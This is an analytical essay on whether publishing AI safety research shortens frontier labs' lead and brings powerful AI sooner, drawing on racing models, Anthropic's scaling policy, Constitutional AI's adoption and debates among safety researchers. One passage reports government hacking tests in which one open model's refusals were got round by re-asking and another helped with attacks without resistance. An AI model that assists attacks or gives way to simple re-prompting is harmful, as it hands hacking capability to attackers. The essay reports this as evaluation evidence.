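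The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 8 points. At 14 points a year, that is nearly seven months of progress, so four months is probably at the low end. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A plausible reason, given by Edwards and Emberson, is that developers of open models may tune them harder to public tests. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased.

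In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

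AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A later open model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Dangerous capabilities in more hands

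AISI cares about the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare. People with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses in software before anyone can download a model that exploits them. Once a developer has released a model's parameters, it can't withdraw them, monitor how people use them or stop users from removing the safeguards.

Suppose followers are 120 days behind the leaders and a safety paper makes training 10 per cent more efficient, a gain worth about 13 days at recent rates of progress. The leaders already have the method, so only the followers benefit. The frontier doesn't move, but defenders have 107 days instead of 120, or 11 per cent less time. If the gap were seven months, they would lose about 6 per cent of their time. The loss is smaller if the followers would soon have learned the method another way, for instance from a former employee of a leading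 laboratory.

Accidents also become more likely when more developers have dangerous systems. If each developer independently had a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident would be 2 per cent with one developer, about 10 per cent with five and about 18 per cent with ten. The followers may be less careful than the leaders. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got round this by asking again. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without any resistance.

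### Why a shorter lead could make the leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how competition could lead developers to neglect safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

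A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses precautions s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning would be less than s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to

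s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore take precautions of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete precautions if its lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, it chooses precautions of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If a safety paper then raises only the second team's capability by 0.03, the lead falls to 0.27, the leader's precautions fall to 0.45 and the chance of disaster rises to 55 per cent.

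If the paper had helped both teams equally, the lead and the chance of disaster would have stayed the same. If it had helped only the leader, the chance of disaster would have fallen to 45 per cent. So in this model, a catch-up gain is more dangerous than one that advances the frontier. But the model doesn't include when powerful AI arrives, so it leaves out the harm of it arriving sooner.

A catch-up gain could also bring another team into the race. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two and five teams, with μ = 1.

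| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The chance of disaster is higher with five teams in every row. But if capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks. The model also implies that the race is safest when teams don't know how capable any of them are. A laboratory's paper could therefore increase the risk by showing rivals how far the laboratory has got, even if they learn no new method from the paper.

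These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured the enmity between AI companies or how much speed they lose by being careful. The model also assumes that there is one race with one winner, and that the leader uses its whole lead for safety. A real company might instead use its lead to launch products or get further ahead, in which case shortening the lead would do less harm. The company might also misjudge how far ahead it is.

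### Anthropic's conditions for pausing

At least one leading company has promised to use a lead for safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, sets out when the company will delay its work because of catastrophic risk. The promise applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.

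In that situation, Anthropic will require a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises to delay if all its competitors at this level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. If neither condition holds, the policy doesn't commit it to waiting.

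The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It says that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level.

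Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* differs less from earlier versions than it seems to. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The July 2026 version adds that the company would strongly consider pausing even when the policy's listed conditions don't apply.

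The policy doesn't specify how many days make a lead significant, and that threshold affects how much harm a catch-up gain does. Suppose Anthropic is 120 days ahead of its nearest rival and would consider any lead above 90 days significant. If Anthropic stops while the rival keeps going, it can wait 30 days before its lead is no longer significant. If the rival has gained 13 days from a safety paper, Anthropic can wait only 17 days.

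| Smallest lead that counts as significant | Longest delay with a 120-day lead | Longest delay with a 107-day lead | Share of the delay lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead at all | 120 days | 107 days | 11% |
| 60 days | 60 days | 47 days | 22% |
| 90 days | 30 days | 17 days | 43% |
| 110 days | 10 days | None | 100% |

A paper that shortens the lead by 11 per cent can shorten the promised delay by much more. But this condition depends only on the nearest competitor, so the concern is papers that help other leading laboratories. A paper that helps only a start-up seven months behind has no effect on it.

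The leading AI companies may already be too close for Anthropic's promise to apply. In Epoch's data from May 2026, OpenAI's best released model scored 159 on the capabilities index, Google's 157 and Anthropic's 156, and the uncertainty in each score was larger than the differences between them. Unreleased models could change the order. If no company has a clear lead, a safety paper can't reduce the time Anthropic promised to spend on safety, though it could prevent a later lead.

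### Who adopted Constitutional AI?

Anthropic's own *Constitutional AI* is a good example of a safety method that spread to other developers. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the company published it in December 2022 as a way to make a model less harmful without collecting many human judgements of harmful text. It has two stages:

1. The model answers a request, criticises its answer according to a principle from a written list (the constitution) and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers.
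2. The model compares pairs of answers according to such principles. These comparisons then take the place of human ones in RLHF.

In the original experiments, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. But the second stage works for any quality a model can judge, so a developer can use it to make a model more helpful as well as less harmful.

Google named Constitutional AI as an inspiration in its December 2023 report on the first Gemini models. It used versions of its content policy as the constitution, and had a model revise answers and choose between them. Google reported that its overall training process fixed most of the harmful text responses it had identified, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness. A safety researcher would hope for this result, although Google didn't publish how much the constitutional part contributed.

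Alibaba's July 2024 report on Qwen2 describes a similar use. The company wrote a set of principles, had its models generate answers that either followed or broke them, and used these answers as training examples. The aims included safety, but the method was also part of a larger system for producing training data with little human work.

DeepSeek used Constitutional AI mainly to improve performance. In its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, the company says it applied the method to questions whose answers a computer can't easily check, using the model's own votes as feedback. DeepSeek credits this with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations, where a judge rates open-ended answers. The company built its first reasoning models from the version of V3 from before this training, so they didn't start with the improvement.

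The method therefore seems to have made some followers' models safer and others more useful, depending on what each developer wanted from it. In a 2023 experiment, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google found that feedback from AI can do both. People preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from a supervised model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a model trained on human feedback. In a separate test, 88 per cent of responses were harmless with AI feedback, 76 per cent with human feedback and 64 per cent with supervised training alone. The researchers estimated that AI feedback cost less than a tenth as much to collect as human feedback.

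It is harder to say how much sooner Anthropic's paper brought these benefits to the followers. By 2023 many developers were using GPT-4 to rate their models' answers, which is close to the second stage. Without the paper, others would probably have begun using AI feedback within months, though perhaps not with a written list of principles.

### Other ways to catch up

Followers can catch up without safety papers by hiring people from leading laboratories, reading ordinary capabilities research and using *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. So a follower that misses one safety paper may still learn its method soon afterwards.

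The fall in the training compute needed to match older models gives an idea of how much followers gain from all these sources together. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. One way of averaging the results gives a 16-fold fall each year, and another gives 60-fold. The overall forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent confidence interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

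Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied that 16- to 26-fold was a reasonable, or slightly high, estimate of the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score. But he thought it overstated the improvement in algorithms. A follower may care more about how much the cost falls than about why. If the fall is 20-fold a year, a follower that waits 120 days needs only 37 per cent as much compute to match the same model.

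At that rate, it takes about 12 days for the cost to fall by as much as a 10 per cent efficiency gain would cut it, with an 80 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 50 days. A paper with a 10 per cent gain would therefore account for about a tenth of what a follower gains during a four-month lag. That is a lot for one paper, but few safety papers offer such a large gain. A 1 per cent gain would save the follower about a day.

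### When followers also become safer

Defenders of publication also point out that sharing a safety method can make followers' models safer. This matters most if the followers would otherwise have reached the same capabilities with weaker protections.

A small extension of the racing model, which isn't in the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, shows when the benefit outweighs the shorter lead. In the earlier example, a safety paper cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.27 and raised the chance of disaster from 50 to 55 per cent. Suppose the paper also cuts the speed lost to each precaution by 20 per cent. The leader can then take precautions of 0.27/(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.56, and the chance of disaster falls to 44 per cent. The paper doesn't raise the risk as long as it cuts the lost speed by at least the same percentage as it cuts the lead, which is 10 per cent here.

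A method that makes careless development less dangerous can raise the overall chance of disaster. Suppose it removes a fifth of the remaining danger at every level of precautions, rather than making precautions easier to take. The second team then has less to fear from hurrying, so the leader must cut its own precautions from 0.45 to 0.27 to stay ahead even if the second team takes none. The chance of disaster rises from 55 to 58 per cent. Real companies don't calculate their risks this precisely, but some might well use a safety improvement as a reason to go faster.

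It also matters which developers adopt the method. Without regulation, a safety method that slows development will appeal mainly to cautious developers, who may then fall behind reckless ones. A capability gain gives reckless developers a reason to adopt the method too. This is an argument for publishing methods whose safety benefit and capability gain are hard to separate. That argument is weaker for methods like Constitutional AI, because each developer writes its own list of principles and can leave out the ones about safety. It is also weaker for open-weight models because, as AISI points out, anyone with a model's parameters can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, while the capability gain remains.

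## How should a small acceleration be weighed against the gain in safety?

Whether a safety paper's research was worth doing depends on how much it speeds up AI and on how much acceleration is acceptable in exchange for a given gain in safety. Dan Hendrycks favours research that leaves general capabilities about where they were, while Paul Christiano would accept some acceleration if the safety gain is large enough.

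### Two ways of deciding

Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and recommend "improving the balance between safety and general capabilities". Their working rule is that researchers should measure a method's effect on both and prefer methods that improve safety alone. Hendrycks later applied this rule to entire research areas. In an overview of open problems, he and a colleague considered how far progress in each area would also advance general capabilities, and said this effect should be minimal for research at scale.

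He also supports the rule against capability externalities because it steers safety researchers towards work that nobody else would do. If making image classifiers harder to fool became the best way to raise their accuracy, he argues, capabilities researchers would flood into that work, and safety researchers should then do something else.

Christiano objects to judging research by its ratio of safety to capabilities. In the 2023 discussion of Sam Altman's interview, he proposed valuing a project at roughly

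S − X × A,

where S is the safety progress it makes, A is the acceleration it causes, and X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. He said he would prefer ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities to one unit of safety with none. By a unit he meant an amount of progress that takes similar work to achieve.

Suppose a team can spend the next year on either of two projects. A tool for monitoring models would produce one unit of safety and no capability gain. A method for making models report their uncertainty would produce ten units of safety and one of capabilities. Under a strict version of Hendrycks's rule, the team builds the monitoring tool. Under Christiano's formula, the tool is worth 1 and the uncertainty method is worth 10 − X, so the team should choose the uncertainty method if X is below 9. If X is between 9 and 10, the method is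 still worth developing, but only if the team can't build the tool instead. If X is above 10, the method does more harm than good.

Hendrycks's rule is easier to check, because a team needs only two measurements. No experiment measures X, so a researcher who wants to do a project can always choose a value of X that permits it.

### How large is X?

Christiano gave no value for X, but the simple model that reproduces his other figures gives a rough one. With 600 safety researchers, 6,000 capabilities researchers and an exponent of 0.3, one extra capabilities researcher speeds up progress by 0.005 per cent. Over a year, that brings AI forward by 26 minutes. In 26 minutes, 600 safety researchers do about 11 researcher-days of work, if we count every day as a working day. If losing this work is the only harm from AI arriving sooner, a researcher-year of capabilities progress removes 0.03 researcher-years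 of safety progress, so X is 0.03.

For X to reach 9, extra time would have to be worth 300 times as much as the technical safety work done in it. Extra time is probably worth more than that work alone, because it also helps governments and the public prepare, but a factor of 300 is hard to defend.

These figures describe an average year of capabilities work. They make Christiano's preference look easy to justify, but a particular paper may produce a much larger gain, so it is better to start from the number of days of acceleration that paper causes. Each day takes 600 researcher-days from the field, or about 1.6 researcher-years.

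The paper in the earlier example gives a 10 per cent gain in training efficiency, which the leading laboratories would take six months on average to rediscover. If a dangerous level of capability is two years away, the paper brings it forward by about five hours on average. The field loses 125 researcher-days as a result, so the paper is worth publishing if it does more for safety than four months of one person's ordinary work. If the dangerous level is only three months away, the paper brings it forward by about seven and a half days. It would then have to do more for safety than 12 years of one person's work, which few papers do.

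Nate Soares doubts that extra safety progress can make up for lost time in this way. In 2022 he wrote that he didn't accept the argument that research is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities. In his example, alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people do at the same time. The other 100 are four pieces that can also be done at the same time, but each takes 25 years however many people help. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal even if it also completes all 900 years of the parallel work, because only 24 years are left for the 25-year pieces.

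An acceleration of a few days would do no harm in this example, because there is a year to spare. In reality nobody knows the margin, so every lost day carries some risk. Suppose the slowest work is equally likely to finish at any time in a 20-year period, and dangerous AI arrives during that period. Losing one day then raises the chance of finishing too late by about 0.014 percentage points. To be worthwhile, a paper that brings dangerous AI a day closer would have to improve the odds of success by more than that, which is hard for one paper but possible.

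Soares supports some theoretical alignment research that might advance capabilities, as long as researchers avoid publishing large advances that are especially likely to bring powerful AI closer.

### A wild guess and a survey

In mid-2023 Christiano made a "wild guess" about one kind of safety work, publishing information about what AI models can and can't do. He put the benefits at 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration. He thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI could cut the risk by tens of per cent, because developers who underestimate their models neglect precautions and because governments respond to demonstrated capabilities. He expected publication to inform outsiders more than it helped developers, who already know roughly what their models can do.

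Christiano ran the organisation that housed ARC Evals, which did this kind of work and later became METR. He anticipated the suspicion that he had found arguments to suit his project, and replied that he had supported it because he already thought its benefits were large. That may be true, but his estimate is still one person's guess about work he wanted to see done. The estimate also doesn't apply to a paper that describes a better training method, since developers would be the main people to learn from it.

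In 2023 Ajeya Cotra ran a survey on a similar question. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety research, and wanted to pay for better measurements of what language models can do in the real world, including benchmarks. She expected this to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits were larger. She asked 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time on reducing AI risk for several years whether the funding would be good or bad on balance, ignoring other uses of the money, and 30 replied.

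| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive, with as much confidence as they ever have on debated questions of AI strategy | 11 |
| Lean positive, with less confidence than that | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were more divided. Only 16 felt positive before thinking it over, and 11 felt torn.

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 people asked, or 53 per cent, would still have been in favour. Cotra's choice of whom to ask matters more than the missing replies. She tried to include the main schools of thought, but people who work full time on AI risk may value information about AI more than other experts do. The survey also wasn't anonymous, and her email said she wanted to launch the programme. A reader pointed out that she had a lot of influence over funding in the field and thought someone independent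 should have run the survey. Cotra disclosed that she was married to Christiano, and she barred ARC Evals from applying for the money.

Soares answered "no idea". He thought there was a good chance that tests of AI systems would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. He thought even accurate tests might not help, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do if a dangerous capability was found. He would have preferred people to work on hard limits to AI capabilities. In terms of Christiano's formula, he objected that S might be small, rather than that the acceleration was large.

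Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on how the money would be spent. He thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training leading models on a wide variety of games, but that projects costing less than $1 million were probably good on balance. He also thought he was more confident than others that slowing AI down is good.

Most of these people thought the benefits of one programme outweighed its harms. The survey doesn't show how much acceleration they would accept for a given gain in safety, so a researcher can't use it to work out how much would be too much for a different project.

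### The case for a stricter standard

Conjecture argues that a favourable estimate isn't enough to justify advancing AI capabilities. It compares doing so to stealing, which most people think is justified only for unusually strong reasons, and says that for capabilities work "the case should be overwhelming". Christiano's estimate of 5 to 10 wouldn't meet this standard, because he could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten.

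Conjecture also distrusts the arguments for advancing capabilities. Because such advances bring greater rewards than alignment work, it expects people to find these arguments sooner and refine them more, whether or not they are right. A researcher could allow for this bias by multiplying their estimate of the acceleration by, say, five. In the example with a dangerous level two years away, the paper would then have to be worth about 20 months of one person's work instead of four.

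This warning applies most clearly to Conjecture's main target, people who advance capabilities on purpose to help alignment. Some researchers still propose this. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny have suggested improving the skills AI systems need for safety research, such as reasoning about messy conceptual questions, so that AI can take over this research before more dangerous capabilities arrive. One critic replies that the lack of these skills also holds back AI research in general. The critic also notices a tension between two arguments for such projects. One is that progress on these skills is easy because the laboratories have neglected them, and the other is that an outsider is unlikely to advance capabilities because the laboratories have already found the easy improvements. Both can be true only if the skills are of little use for capabilities research, which is the point in dispute.

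The *unilateralist's curse* is a further argument for strictness. When several groups can each act alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Suppose ten groups have independently found the same harmful result, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If they published only when a majority agreed, the chance would fall to about 0.015 per cent.

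But requiring everyone's agreement creates the opposite problem. If the result is beneficial and each group has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one group blocks it. So the curse is a reason to ask others and follow the majority, rather than to refuse whenever someone objects. Christiano agrees that small groups shouldn't act against the consensus on risk, and said he would become more sceptical about sharing information if most people in a relevant community opposed it. It isn't feasible to survey dozens of senior researchers about every safety paper, but it is feasible for a research area or a large funding programme.

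Christiano argues that caution doesn't always favour doing less, because keeping the public ignorant of what AI can do could also easily have catastrophic consequences. This argument is strong for information about dangerous capabilities but weaker for an ordinary safety method that also improves capabilities, since a delay of a few months would rarely be catastrophic.

### What it would cost to avoid whole areas

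A strict rule could also keep safety researchers away from useful subjects. Christiano thinks many kinds of safety progress come from solving problems that today's AI systems have, and that solving such problems is also a large part of how the field makes AI better. He says that if safety researchers avoid all such work indefinitely, they will never make even the easy improvements in many areas.

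If a strict rule led 30 per cent of safety researchers to switch to projects that are half as useful, the field would lose 15 per cent of its output, as if everyone had stopped work for 55 days a year. By Christiano's informal estimate, the side effects of all safety research bring AI forward by less than four days a year. Avoiding all of them would be worthwhile only if it reduced the field's output by less than 1 per cent. If rare decisive insights made the true acceleration 22 days a year, the rule could reduce output by up to 6 per cent and still be worthwhile.

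Hendrycks can reply that his rule would make far fewer people switch, because it covers only general capabilities and he thinks interpretability and some research on honesty have no significant side effects. If he is right about those areas, the rule sacrifices little safety and the two approaches usually lead to the same choice of projects. The rule is also a sensible way to choose between two projects that would improve safety equally. It sacrifices much more when the project with the side effect would improve safety far more than the alternative, as in Christiano's example.

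### How does a few days compare with a year or two?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, whereas current models are an almost endless source of insight. If he is right, a day of acceleration does more harm now than it did when Christiano proposed his formula.

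In late November, Amodei (2026) made the proposal more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recommending that the law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that the company has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

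Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that these measures would gain much less than a year. He uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table compares his median estimates with the informal estimates of how much safety work and ChatGPT have sped up AI.

| Measure or event | Estimated effect on when powerful AI arrives |
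|---|---|
| The slowdown Amodei hopes for | 1 to 2 years later |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model | About 2 months later for AI that fully automates AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A wait of 14 days for each new model | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks later, respectively |
| A six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days later |
| A year of side effects from all safety research, at Christiano's limit | Less than 4 days sooner |
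| One 10 per cent efficiency gain that nobody else would have found in time | 13 days sooner |
| ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks sooner (Christiano) or 8 to 16 weeks sooner (Habryka) |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's, and all of them depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI will speed up its own development.

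The side effects of safety research are small compared with an extra year or two. At Christiano's limit of four days a year, they would take about a century to use up one extra year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra year would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent, and that each day contributes equally. Four days would then be worth about 0.1 percentage points. Anyone who thinks each year of safety research reduces the risk by more than that should accept its side effects.

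Still, four days is slightly more than the estimated gain from Anthropic's six-week delay. Someone who thinks four days is too little to matter should think the same of that delay's effect on the pace of AI progress. The delay may have had other benefits, since Amodei says it helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Some critics think a year or two is far too little. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate and compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down a little. If many years are needed, a few days are an even smaller share of the time needed.

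Amodei thinks his company, Anthropic, can do more to raise the industry's safety standards when it is in the lead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He judges that the strategy of staying ahead has been worthwhile, but doesn't estimate how much acceleration it caused. Because Anthropic also profits from being ahead, Conjecture would hold a judgement like this to a higher standard.

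The 14-day wait will force Anthropic to decide what counts as safety research. According to a sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, safety work such as alignment and security is exempt from the wait, and the company itself draws the line between this work and capabilities research. A safety team could therefore use a new model on its first day to develop a method that also makes the next model 10 per cent cheaper to train. If no other developer would have found the method in time, it could bring powerful AI forward by about 13 days. Lifland expects the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by slightly more than that.
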